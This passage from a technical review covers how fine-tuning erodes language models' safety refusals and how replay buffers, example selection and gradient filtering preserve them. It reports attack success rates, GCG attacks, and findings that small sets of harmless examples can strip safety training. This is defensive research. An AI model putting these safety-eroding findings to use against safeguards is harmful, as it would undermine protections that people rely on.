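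The form of the stored prompts also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than a model trained on instructions. A buffer filled from a single source may therefore preserve refusal mainly for requests phrased like the ones in that source.

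For a model that already refuses, even smaller buffers can work. Alssum and colleagues varied the size of DER's buffer while training Llama 2 on 5,000 examples, which were mostly mathematics problems but included a tenth that were harmful. Plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 76.7%. The ASR was 3.5% with 50 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250, while the mathematics score stayed between 20.4% and 21.8%. They did not measure over-refusal at each buffer size, so it is unclear whether the smaller buffers also caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) tested 50 to 1,000 added safety examples and also found benefits at the bottom of that range.

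These results depend on good stored answers. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The average ASR was 20.2% without safety data. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered it to 7.5%, but random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%, which they attribute to noisy examples in that dataset. Adding more BeaverTails data raised ASR further, so a larger buffer does not make up for bad examples. Where more safety data did lower ASR, over-refusal generally rose.

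Zhang and colleagues also had the model rewrite the stored answers in its own words. On Llama, this lowered the ASR to 21.5% with BeaverTails, where the original answers were poor examples, but raised it to 12.2% with Aegis, where they were good ones. The two other models they tested showed the same pattern.

A large buffer does no comparable harm on ordinary tasks. *FOREVER* trained a small Qwen model on 15 language tasks with 1,000 examples each. When it enlarged the buffer from 2% of each task's data (20 examples) to 50%, average performance rose steadily from 42.5 to 46.4. A developer protecting only task skills can store as many examples as memory and computing time allow, but a buffer of refusals may reach its limit much sooner, when the model begins refusing ordinary users' requests.

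### Switching the two signals on and off

ER trains on stored answers, DER on logits, and DER++ on both, so comparing all three with plain fine-tuning separates the effects of the two signals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran this comparison with the same buffer, number of updates and settings for all three replay methods, and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to either 0 or 1. The buffer contained 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. They kept only harmful requests that the starting model already refused and harmless requests that it already answered. However, the stored answers came from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, not from the model itself.

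Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were trained on code completion, German-language summaries and science questions. The table shows results measured after the final task, averaged over three task orders.

| | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard refused | Mistral: XSTest refused | Llama: ASR | Llama: OR-Bench-hard refused | Llama: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
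| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| ER (answers) | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| DER (logits) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| DER++ (both) | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

ER nearly eliminated harmful answers in both models. On Mistral, it also raised refusals of the difficult harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard from 13.0% to 66.4%. Llama already refused most of those requests, so the effect on Llama is easier to see on XSTest, where refusals rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. DER kept both models close to where they started. DER++ was between ER and DER on most measures. On Mistral, its ASR and OR-Bench-hard refusal rate were much closer to ER's, while its XSTest refusal rate was about midway.

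ER added to Mistral's safety behaviour rather than just preserving it. The starting model answered about half of the harmful requests, and training on stored refusals brought the final ASR 51 points below that model's. Studies that compare replay only with plain fine-tuning can't distinguish restoring old behaviour from adding new safety training, because both lower the ASR.

The results also bear on whether replay helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or simply makes it refuse more of everything. If refusal scores for the two kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, the refusal rates give a rough estimate of how far apart the curves are. For Mistral, on HarmBench and OR-Bench-hard, the gap is 1.1 standard deviations at the start, 1.2 after plain fine-tuning, 1.0 with DER and 1.2 with DER++. DER++ therefore seems mostly to have moved the threshold for refusing.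 With ER the gap is 1.9, which would be a real improvement in telling the two kinds apart, but the estimate depends on two or three harmful answers per 240 requests.

Plain fine-tuning made Llama less safe, but the gap grew from 1.0 to 1.5, so by this measure the model became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Small differences in the gap mean little, because the calculation counts every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal and the two sets of requests come from different benchmarks.

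Several checks support the main contrast between ER and DER. Because replay involves more updates and different batches, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reran plain fine-tuning with the replay procedure but no replay loss. Average ASR changed by at most 3.3 points and over-refusal by at most 2.9. Across three random seeds on one task order, Mistral's ASR averaged 75.3% after plain fine-tuning, 1.1% with ER and 45.4% with DER. They also tested all four methods on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, but in only one task order. Its refusals on OR-Bench-hard rose from 79.0% at the start to 91.6% with ER and 82.4% with DER. Its ASR fell from 2.1% to 1.2% with ER and did not change with DER.

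The contrast also held for harmful requests from other collections. On AdvBench, Mistral's ASR was 35.8% at the start, 66.3% after plain fine-tuning, 30.3% with DER and 0% with ER. But on the harmful part of OR-Bench, Llama's ASR with DER++ was 4.7%, slightly above its initial 4.1%. Automated judges produced all the figures, and none of the tests involved an attacker who adapts to the model.

### Why DER keeps the faults of the starting model

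DER's replay loss is lowest when the model's logits equal those of the starting model, whether that model's answers were good or bad. If the buffer had paired a refusal with a harmful request that Mistral originally answered willingly, DER would still have trained Mistral to give the willing answer the same logits, while ER would have trained it to refuse.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed requests that Mistral handled badly from the buffer, so DER never directly copied a harmful answer. Mistral's ASR was still 46.7% after DER, because preserving its behaviour on the requests it handled well did not correct its behaviour on the others. ER used the same well-handled requests but made the model much more certain of refusing them. That certainty generalised, so the model also refused harmful requests it used to answer and harmless ones it used to help with.

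Llama had the opposite problem, refusing too much, and DER preserved that too. Plain fine-tuning cut Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 72.4% to 11.1%, which might have helped users, but the ASR also rose to 38.3%. DER also stayed closer than ER to the starting model's internal representation of refusal, though on Mistral this came with a far higher rate of harmful answers.

A developer who is satisfied with the starting model's behaviour therefore has good reason to use DER. On Llama, it kept both ASR and over-refusal within 2.5 points of their original levels, while plain fine-tuning moved them by 32.5 and 61.3 points. If the starting model is unsafe, it needs more safety training first, and DER can then preserve the improved behaviour. Alssum and colleagues worked in that order, which helps explain why their ASRs with DER were much lower than the 46.7% on Mistral.

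The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in DER++ set the balance between correcting a model and preserving its existing behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which does not give the two terms equal influence because cross-entropy and an average squared difference between logits can differ greatly in size. A smaller $\beta$ might keep Mistral's ASR low with fewer refusals of harmless requests. They left the choice of weights and the effects of buffer size to later work.

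### Harmless requests in the buffer

Another way to limit over-refusal is to store more examples of helpful answers to requests that sound alarming but are harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried this on Mistral with DER++, changing the mix from 70% harmful and 30% harmless to an even split while keeping the buffer at 500 examples.

| Mistral with DER++ | ASR, 70:30 | ASR, 50:50 | OR-Bench-hard refused, 70:30 | OR-Bench-hard refused, 50:50 |
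|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, summaries, code | 8.3% | 13.8% | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 6.7% | 7.9% | 64.6% | 50.0% |

In the first task order, the even split led to 13 more harmful answers out of 240 and 54 fewer needless refusals out of 500. In the second, it led to 3 more harmful answers and 73 fewer needless refusals. For most purposes, the drop in refusals outweighs the extra harmful answers, but the model still refused about half of the difficult harmless requests, compared with 13.0% before fine-tuning. On XSTest, the even split lowered refusals by at most 1.6 points. The experiment covered only one model and two task orders, so it can't establish the best ratio.

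*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports larger improvements from a similar change in safety training. The experiment first trained models only on difficult harmful prompts, then repeated the training with one harmless prompt added for every harmful one. The added prompts were written in the style of attempts to trick a model. In the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmless prompts in that style fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, and refusals of plainly worded ones fell from 32–36% to 14–17%. On WildJailbreak, ASR rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the harmful prompts were the hardest ones and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were random. Unlike the change from 70:30 to 50:50, this change doubled the total number of prompts and kept the number of harmful ones the same, so the model had just as many examples to learn refusal from.

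The wording of the harmless examples may explain some of the over-refusal that remained in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models. Their harmful examples were direct requests, while their harmless ones were written like trick prompts. A model could fit such a buffer by learning to refuse direct questions on sensitive subjects, and OR-Bench-hard and XSTest consist largely of harmless questions of that kind. A simple test would be to store harmless requests worded as directly as the harmful ones. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, however, harmless trick-style prompts also reduced refusals of plain ones, which suggests that wording isn't the full explanation.

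### Skills survived the same training that changed refusal

The loss of safety after plain fine-tuning depended heavily on the order of the tasks. Across the six orders, Mistral's final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% and Llama's from 19.6% to 52.1%. For both models, the two orders that ended with science questions were the worst. Llama's final ASR averaged 47.7% when it learned science questions last, but learning them first raised its ASR only from 5.8% to 10.4%. Testing Llama after fine-tuning on science questions alone would therefore have made the task look fairly safe.

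ASR didn't rise with every new task. In one order, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% as it learned to complete code, though it never returned to its original level. ASR also rose when the task stayed the same. Training on three successive portions of the same code data, 5,000 examples in all, raised it by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

With replay, the order of training made little difference. Across all six orders, Mistral finished between 6.2% and 8.8% with DER++, and Llama between 0.8% and 2.1%. This consistency helps a company that can't predict what its customers will train a model on next.

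Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how much of each earlier task the model forgot, so their study is one of the few to directly compare task forgetting with safety forgetting in the same training runs. Scores on the two earlier tasks fell from their peak by an average of at most 2.3 points after plain fine-tuning and at most 1.2 with replay. In the six plain fine-tuning runs, ASR rose by an average of 16.6 points in Mistral and 27.7 in Llama, and Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell by 60 points. With DER++, Mistral's refusals on the same test rose by 48.5 points.

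Scores on newly learned tasks were just as uninformative about safety behaviour. Mistral's code completion score rose from 9.8 before training to a final score between 53.2 and 54.1 on a 100-point scale under all four methods. A reader could not use the task scores alone to distinguish a Mistral model that answers 70% of harmful requests from one that answers 1% of them and refuses two thirds of difficult harmless ones.

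The comparison has limits. The task scores use three different scales, and a two-point loss matters more for a summary score of about 23 than for an accuracy above 90%. The study also compared safety with its level before all three tasks, whereas the model could forget a skill only after learning it. Ordinary forgetting can be much worse in other settings. When *FOREVER* trained its small Qwen model on 15 tasks without protection against forgetting, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 27.4 points.

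The buffer also contained only safety examples, with no code, summaries or science questions, so the experiment can't show whether replay protects a skill as well as it protects refusal when both are in the buffer. In these sequences, the skills survived nearly intact without any examples in the buffer, while refusal changed drastically without replay and changed drastically in the other direction with ER and DER++.

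### When to replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado shuffled stored examples into the new data, which spreads replay evenly over training. But forgetting is faster at the start. *FOREVER* measured how quickly the loss on old tasks rose while its model learned new ones. The loss rose by an average of 0.0023 per step in the first 60 steps, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300.

*FOREVER* therefore schedules replay by how far the weights have moved. If $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after step $t$, the distance travelled since the start of the task is

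$$\tau_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_{i-1} \rVert_2 .$$

The distance the weights move in the first 24 training steps counts as one "day". The model then trains on the buffer after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days, a schedule taken from research on how people retain what they memorise. Early updates are large, so the days pass quickly and replay is frequent at first, then less so. During replay, an added penalty keeps the weights close to their values at the end of the previous task, and it is stronger when the weights are changing fast.

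The table compares schedules on one sequence of 15 tasks. For backward transfer, values closer to zero mean less forgetting.

| Replay schedule in *FOREVER* | Average performance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent at first, then rarer | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Evenly spaced | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Only after the new task | 40.9 | −6.9 |
| Rare at first, then more frequent | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Measuring the days in training steps instead of weight changes gave a performance score of 41.3 and a forgetting score of −3.9. This reduced performance less than even spacing did but caused slightly more forgetting, so concentrating replay early and timing it by weight changes both contribute to the benefit. On Llama-3.1-8B, one pass through the data took 6.9 minutes with this method, compared with 5.6 for simply mixing stored examples into every batch.

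Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, tried to reduce the number of replayed examples. Many continual learning experiments replay one stored example for every new one, which doubles the compute needed for training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used one stored example for every ten new ones. Hickok trained an image classifier on 20 tasks of six classes each, with little replay during each task and a "consolidation" phase afterward that used only stored examples. With one stored example for every four new ones, this method reached an average accuracy of 74.2%, slightly above the 73.8% from standard replay, and needed 55% fewer replayed examples. When Hickok also averaged the weights from before and after each task, the method matched standard replay's accuracy with 65% fewer replayed examples.

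Hickok's best results came from some replay during the new task and more afterwards. The schedule that did poorly in *FOREVER* also had replay at the end, but it had none during the task, so the two studies may not conflict.

Neither study measures safety. *FOREVER* reports performance on language tasks, and Hickok reports image classification accuracy. Their advice may still carry over in part, since refusal also tends to disappear early in training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on database queries, most of the rise in ASR came within the first 10 steps. *FOREVER*'s first replay comes only after step 24, when much of that damage could already have happened. This may not matter for the finished model, because a few refusal examples can restore refusal after it is lost, but it would matter to a company that keeps a model in use while it continues to learn.

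A consolidation phase is riskier for teaching refusal than for teaching image classes. Training on safety examples alone could make the model refuse harmless requests too. A final consolidation phase would need to include harmless requests, and developers would have to measure over-refusal afterwards, because this is the model's last training before people use it.

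## Which examples should be kept or left out?

Too many stored refusals make a model overcautious, so a refusal buffer has to stay fairly small. The choice of examples therefore matters more than it does for an ordinary skill. Developers can also leave out the examples in the new data that most weaken refusal.

### Three classical ways to fill a buffer

*Reservoir sampling*, which Buzzega and colleagues used, gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. The first $M$ examples fill it. After that, the $n$-th example enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. The method does not require knowing where one task ends and the next begins, but Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, warn that rare kinds of example may never enter the buffer.

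*Herding* selects examples whose average resembles the average of their class. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, used it for image classifiers. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes for image $x$, and $\mu$ the average of these features over the whole class. The $k$-th stored image is then

$$p_k = \arg\min_{x}\Big\lVert \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big[\varphi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\Big]\Big\rVert .$$

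iCaRL chooses images by herding, which means that each new image brings the average features of the stored set as close as possible to the class average. The images are kept in the order they were chosen. A buffer of $K$ images has room for $K/t$ per class once there are $t$ classes, so iCaRL deletes images from the end of each list as classes are added, and those that remain still approximate the average. In practice, herding may add little. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) repeated the iCaRL experiment with randomly chosen images and found no significant difference in accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the features change as the network learns, so a set that matched the average at one stage may not match it at the next.

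*Gradient-based sample selection* (GSS), from Aljundi and colleagues, aims for variety instead. If $g$ is the gradient on the new data and $g_i$ the gradient on old example $i$, a small training step does not raise the loss on that example as long as $\langle g, g_i\rangle \ge 0$. Every old example thus rules out some directions of training. A good buffer should rule out nearly the same directions as the full set of old examples, and this is roughly what happens when the stored gradients point in directions as different as possible:

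$$\min_{\mathcal{M}}\; \sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal{M}} \cos\omega_{ij}.$$

Here $\omega_{ij}$ is the angle between the gradients of stored examples $i$ and $j$. Finding the best set exactly is slow for large buffers, so the team also devised a greedy version. It compares each example with a few random members of the buffer, and an example that closely resembles another is more likely to be replaced. On handwritten digits learned two at a time, greedy GSS reached 82.6% accuracy with a buffer of 300 images and 84.8% with 500, while random selection reached 37.5% and 57.9%. Grouping images by their features and storing some from each group reached 75.8% and 83.4%, so much of the benefit came from variety in general. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) notes that greedy GSS can still discard an informative example, since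 it picks candidates for replacement partly by chance, and that it does nothing to balance the classes.

### How a representative buffer can miss the boundary

Suppose a model gives every request a score and refuses those that score above 0. A developer has 100 harmful requests, of which 96 are blatant and score +4, and four are subtle and score +1. The developer also has 100 harmless requests, of which 96 are plainly innocent and score −4, and four sound alarming and score −1.

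The average position of the harmful requests is 3.88. If herding selects ten of them, all ten are blatant, because adding a subtle one would move the average of such a small set too far from 3.88. The same happens with the harmless requests. Reservoir sampling does only slightly better, because a random buffer of 20 from the 200 requests has a 65% chance of containing none of the four subtle harmful ones.

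Suppose that fine-tuning moves the cut-off from 0 to +2. The model still handles every request in the herded buffer and 98% of the full collection correctly, but it answers all four subtle harmful requests. Training on the buffer would resist the move only weakly. With cross-entropy loss and the cut-off at 0, the gradient on the cut-off has a magnitude of 0.02 for a blatant request and 0.27 for a subtle one.

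GSS might not solve this problem, because it compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size. The subtle requests would enter the buffer only if their gradients also pointed in an unusual direction. Losing two points of accuracy on rare cases may be acceptable for an ordinary task, but it matters more for refusal, because attackers look for the cases near the boundary and over-refusal tests such as OR-Bench-hard contain them.

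### Choosing refusals from many kinds of harm

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tested two criteria for choosing safety examples: whether the answer refuses a harmful request, and whether the set covers many kinds of harm. The examples came from the 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues had published. A classifier sorted them into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals and ordinary help. Even this curated collection contained needless refusals, such as a lecture to a user who asked about robbery laws in Kentucky. In a trial with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most.

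The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, which a language model had labelled by category of harm. One selection rule drew equally from every category, a second did the same but used only refusals of harmful requests, and a third took the examples closest to each category's centre. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that includes versions strengthened with attack techniques. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

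| Safety examples added | Random | Equal categories | Equal categories, refusals only | Closest to category centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 28.6% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 23.9% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Using both criteria beat random selection at every size, but the confidence intervals overlap except at 150 examples. The number of examples mattered more than how they were selected, since going from 150 to 250 random examples cut the ASR by 13 points, whereas choosing the 150 more carefully cut it by 7. A second measure, which scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), showed the same pattern. With 150 examples, the average score was 1.48 for random selection and 1.19 for refusals from equal categories, compared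 with 2.37 for no safety data. The largest reduction in the abstract, 41%, came from adding 100 examples, which is 0.5% of the training data, not the 0.05% given in the abstract.

Of these rules, the one based on category centres is the most similar to herding. It did much better than random selection with 100 examples, about the same with 250, and worse with 500 and 1,000. We would expect this if a model learns the basic pattern quickly from central examples, after which more of them are redundant, but each size was tested in only one run.

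Over-refusal on XSTest rose noticeably as the number of safety examples increased, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without listing the rates. It discusses the size of the set but not whether refusals alone make a model more cautious than the same number of random examples. They might well, because selecting only refusals leaves out the examples of ordinary help.

The main model is also an imperfect test of forgetting. It is listed in the paper as Llama 2 7B, Meta's name for the version without safety training, so the added examples may have taught it to refuse for the first time. Smaller tests used models already trained to follow instructions, which is closer to replay. With 100 examples, drawing refusals equally from each category instead of at random lowered the harm score from 0.83 to 0.70 on Llama 3 Instruct and from 1.09 to 0.97 on Qwen2.5 Instruct.

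### Coreset selection against random choice

No published study appears to have tested herding, GSS or another standard coreset algorithm against random selection for a safety replay buffer of the same size. The nearest equivalent selects data for the original safety training. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, learn a weight $\gamma_i$ for each safety example and keep the examples with the highest weights. They solve

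$$\min_{w}\; f\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \gamma_i(w)\,g_i(\theta),$$

where $g_i$ is the loss on safety example $i$, $h$ the loss on a set of harmful answers and $f$ the loss on safe answers to the same requests. The inner problem trains the model on the weighted examples, which the program approximates with one training step. The model then takes a step of size $\alpha$ towards giving harmful answers. An example earns a higher weight if it helps the model to keep giving safe answers after that step.

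The team chose 5,000 of the 11,604 safety examples in BeaverTails to train Llama 2 7B. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 mathematics problems, replacing 0% to 30% of them with harmful examples. On average, it gave harmful answers to 61.6% of harmful requests, compared with 65.1% after random selection and 62.1% after training on all the safety examples. With a second safety data set, from which the team kept half, the figures were 25.9% for the team's selection, 29.5% for random selection and 25.9% for all the examples.

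The advantage of about 3.5 points is small and depends on $\alpha$. Across six values of $\alpha$, the harmful rate in the default test ranged from 61.3% to 66.3%, and three of the six gave a higher rate than random selection's 65.1%. Selection also took 3.9 hours, more than twice the time it saved in safety training, although a developer can reuse the chosen set for other models. The team measured accuracy on the new task but not over-refusal.

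*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on 700 selected safety examples made models about as safe as training on all 40,000, which had cut the attack success rate from 19–38% to 1–2.5%. It compared its selection method only with using the full set, keyword matching and a language model acting as judge. Small random sets can also restore refusal, so these results don't establish how much the selection contributed.

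### Similarity to the new task

A company that fine-tunes models for customers sees each customer's data before training starts, so it could choose safety examples to suit that data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues asked whether those examples should resemble the new task in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025). They ranked about 7,700 safety examples by the average similarity between the model's internal representation of each example and its representations of the new data. They safety-trained Llama 2 7B on the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar or 5,000 random ones, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries. In some runs they also mixed safety examples into the new data, at 3% of the total, which amounts to replay.

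| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Alpaca with 3% safety examples | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Summaries with 3% safety examples | 4.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The least similar examples gave the safest of the three models, but without replay they beat random selection by less than two points, and differences between runs may be at least that large. When the team repeated the Alpaca test with 1,000 safety examples, random selection did worst, at 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar examples. The gaps were wider on Llama 2 13B. After fine-tuning on summaries, the model trained on the most similar examples gave harmful answers 80.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the least similar. The models trained on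 similar examples were already less safe before fine-tuning, which explains part of that gap.

Adding 3% safety examples to the new data reduced harmful answers far more than the choice between the three sets of 5,000 did. It lowered the rate of harmful answers by 17 to 22 points on Alpaca and by over 30 on summaries for the models trained on those sets, and by 11 and 27 points respectively for the model trained on all 7,700 examples. Replay is therefore a better option than selecting examples for a company that can do only one.

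Liu and colleagues also tested the least-similar rule. On BeaverTails it did worse than random selection, with 76.7% harmful answers against 65.1%, and on their second data set the two were about level. The stored answers may explain why these results differ from those of Hsiung and colleagues, who took their requests from BeaverTails but replaced the answers with those of a safety-trained Llama model. Liu and colleagues used the original answers, which Zhang and colleagues had found to be noisy. A rule that selects unusual examples may pick many of the bad ones.

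Neither experiment varied the buffer, and the best examples to store could be those similar to the new task. Safety training on dissimilar examples may last longer because the new task hardly disturbs what the model learned from them. But replay is most useful where the new task does cause disturbance, so a buffer of dissimilar examples might rehearse refusals that were never at risk. Until someone tests this, the results give no reason to choose buffer examples by similarity, and the failure on BeaverTails is a reason to check the quality of stored answers first.

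### Leaving out new examples with large gradients

Some harmless training examples damage safety much more than others. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 chosen at random. Removing the most damaging examples could therefore protect refusal without any stored safety data.

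Bach and colleagues select by the size of the gradient. For each batch of new examples, their program

1. computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the mean, which removes about 32%,
2. computes the length of the gradient, $G_i = \lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\theta)\rVert_2$, for the examples that remain,
3. finds the median length, and
4. trains only on the examples closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

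They first tried the idea on Dolly. Training on a random fifth of its 15,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 2.1% to 12.7%. The fifth with the largest gradients raised it to 18.4%, and the fifth with gradients nearest the median raised it to only 5.8%. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly harmless questions with very short answers, and more than a quarter were classification tasks. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median and 201.7 for those with the smallest gradients. A chat model usually writes a full reply, so a one-word answer produces a large error. This fits Qi and colleagues' account, in which task data disturb refusal through the first few tokens of the answer.

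In the main experiment, three models learned four data sets in turn: Dolly, mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2). The competing methods included a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities (KL), elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and O-LoRA, which confines each task's update to directions perpendicular to those used for earlier tasks. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages of training and three random seeds.

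| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients nearest the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Training on less data explains some of the improvement. On Qwen2.5, training on a random fifth of the data beat plain fine-tuning by 5.6 points, compared with 26.5 for median selection. On Llama, the random fifth accounts for almost half of the improvement. Median selection's lead over O-LoRA is less certain, because ASRs varied widely from stage to stage. On Qwen2.5, the standard deviation was 7.1 points for median selection and 19.7 for O-LoRA. Median selection also had lower ASRs than O-LoRA in two other task orders on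 Llama (1.0% vs. 1.2% and 0.8% vs. 4.0%). On HarmBench, median selection scored 5.0%, O-LoRA 10.0% and plain fine-tuning 27.8%.

Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safest on all three models, but average task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with median-gradient examples. Bach and colleagues recommend median-gradient examples by default and those with the smallest gradients where safety matters most.

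The fraction of each batch kept made little difference. On Qwen3, keeping 60% gave an attack success rate of 6.6%, close to the 6.0% from keeping 20% and far below the 16.6% of plain fine-tuning. The loss filter alone keeps about 68% of a batch, so at the 60% setting the gradient step removes few more examples. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the loss filter, which needs far less compute. The full method takes about 50% longer than plain fine-tuning.

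To check whether large updates were the problem, the team tried gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit but still trains on every example. The best limit lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They concluded that the choice of training examples matters, not the size of the update. The test gives this conclusion less support than it appears to, because their optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Shrinking all the gradients by a similar factor therefore barely reduces the size of the updates.

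### Better safety without better memory

The same experiment measured how much of the earlier tasks each model forgot. The table gives backward transfer in percentage points, where a negative number means forgetting.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −1.7 | +0.2 | −18.5 |
| Random fifth of the data | +0.4 | +0.8 | −19.8 |
| KL penalty | −0.9 | −1.1 | −15.5 |
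| O-LoRA | −8.8 | +6.4 | −12.4 |
| Gradients nearest the median | −1.8 | −1.7 | −4.3 |

On Qwen2.5 and Llama, median selection cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than half but preserved earlier tasks no better than plain fine-tuning. O-LoRA also more than halved the ASR on Qwen2.5, but it caused far more forgetting of earlier tasks than plain fine-tuning did. A developer who chose a method for Qwen2.5 by backward transfer would pick the random fifth of the examples, which had an ASR of 31.1%.

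Median selection protected both only on Qwen3. Mathematics accuracy there fell from 76.6% to 40.4% over the later tasks with plain fine-tuning, and from 69.9% to 61.8% with median selection. Accuracy started lower with median selection because the model learned from fewer and easier examples. Bach and colleagues did not report over-refusal. Median selection should be less likely than replay to increase it, since it adds no refusals to training, but it might not correct a model that is already overcautious.

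### The direction of the gradient

A filter on gradient size can miss examples that weaken safety but produce only small errors. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100 Alpaca examples whose answers were lists, such as three tips for staying healthy. This raised the share of harmful answers from 6.7% to 72.7% in the Llama 2 7B model that had trained on 5,000 random safety examples. The list answers are longer than the terse ones that median selection mostly removes, and they resemble what a chat model would write anyway, so their gradients may not stand out.

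Reddy and colleagues use the gradient's direction instead. They compare each new example's gradient with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers, and remove the 20% of the data whose gradients match most closely. To reduce the computation, they use a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, compute gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compress each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Processing all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning collection, took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

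They then fine-tuned three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. This is a much harder test than asking directly.

| ASR under GCG | All of Tulu 3 | After filtering by a language model | After filtering by gradient direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
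| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter also worked better than removing a random fifth of the data, so the improvement did not come only from less training. Over-refusal and task scores usually stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. Filtering with a language model that judged each example by its content made almost no difference, which supports the view that the damaging examples don't look dangerous. The kinds of example that the gradient filter removed more often included mathematics solutions with error messages from failed code, word problems solved in running prose, and simple requests to write a function. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they have not tested this by removing only one kind of example.

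## Can training updates be steered away from safety behaviour?

Reddy and colleagues drop a training example when its gradient points in a harmful direction. Gradient projection instead keeps the example and removes only the part of its update that would damage earlier behaviour.

### How projection works

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new task and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the loss on some safety examples. A training step changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the safety loss changes by approximately

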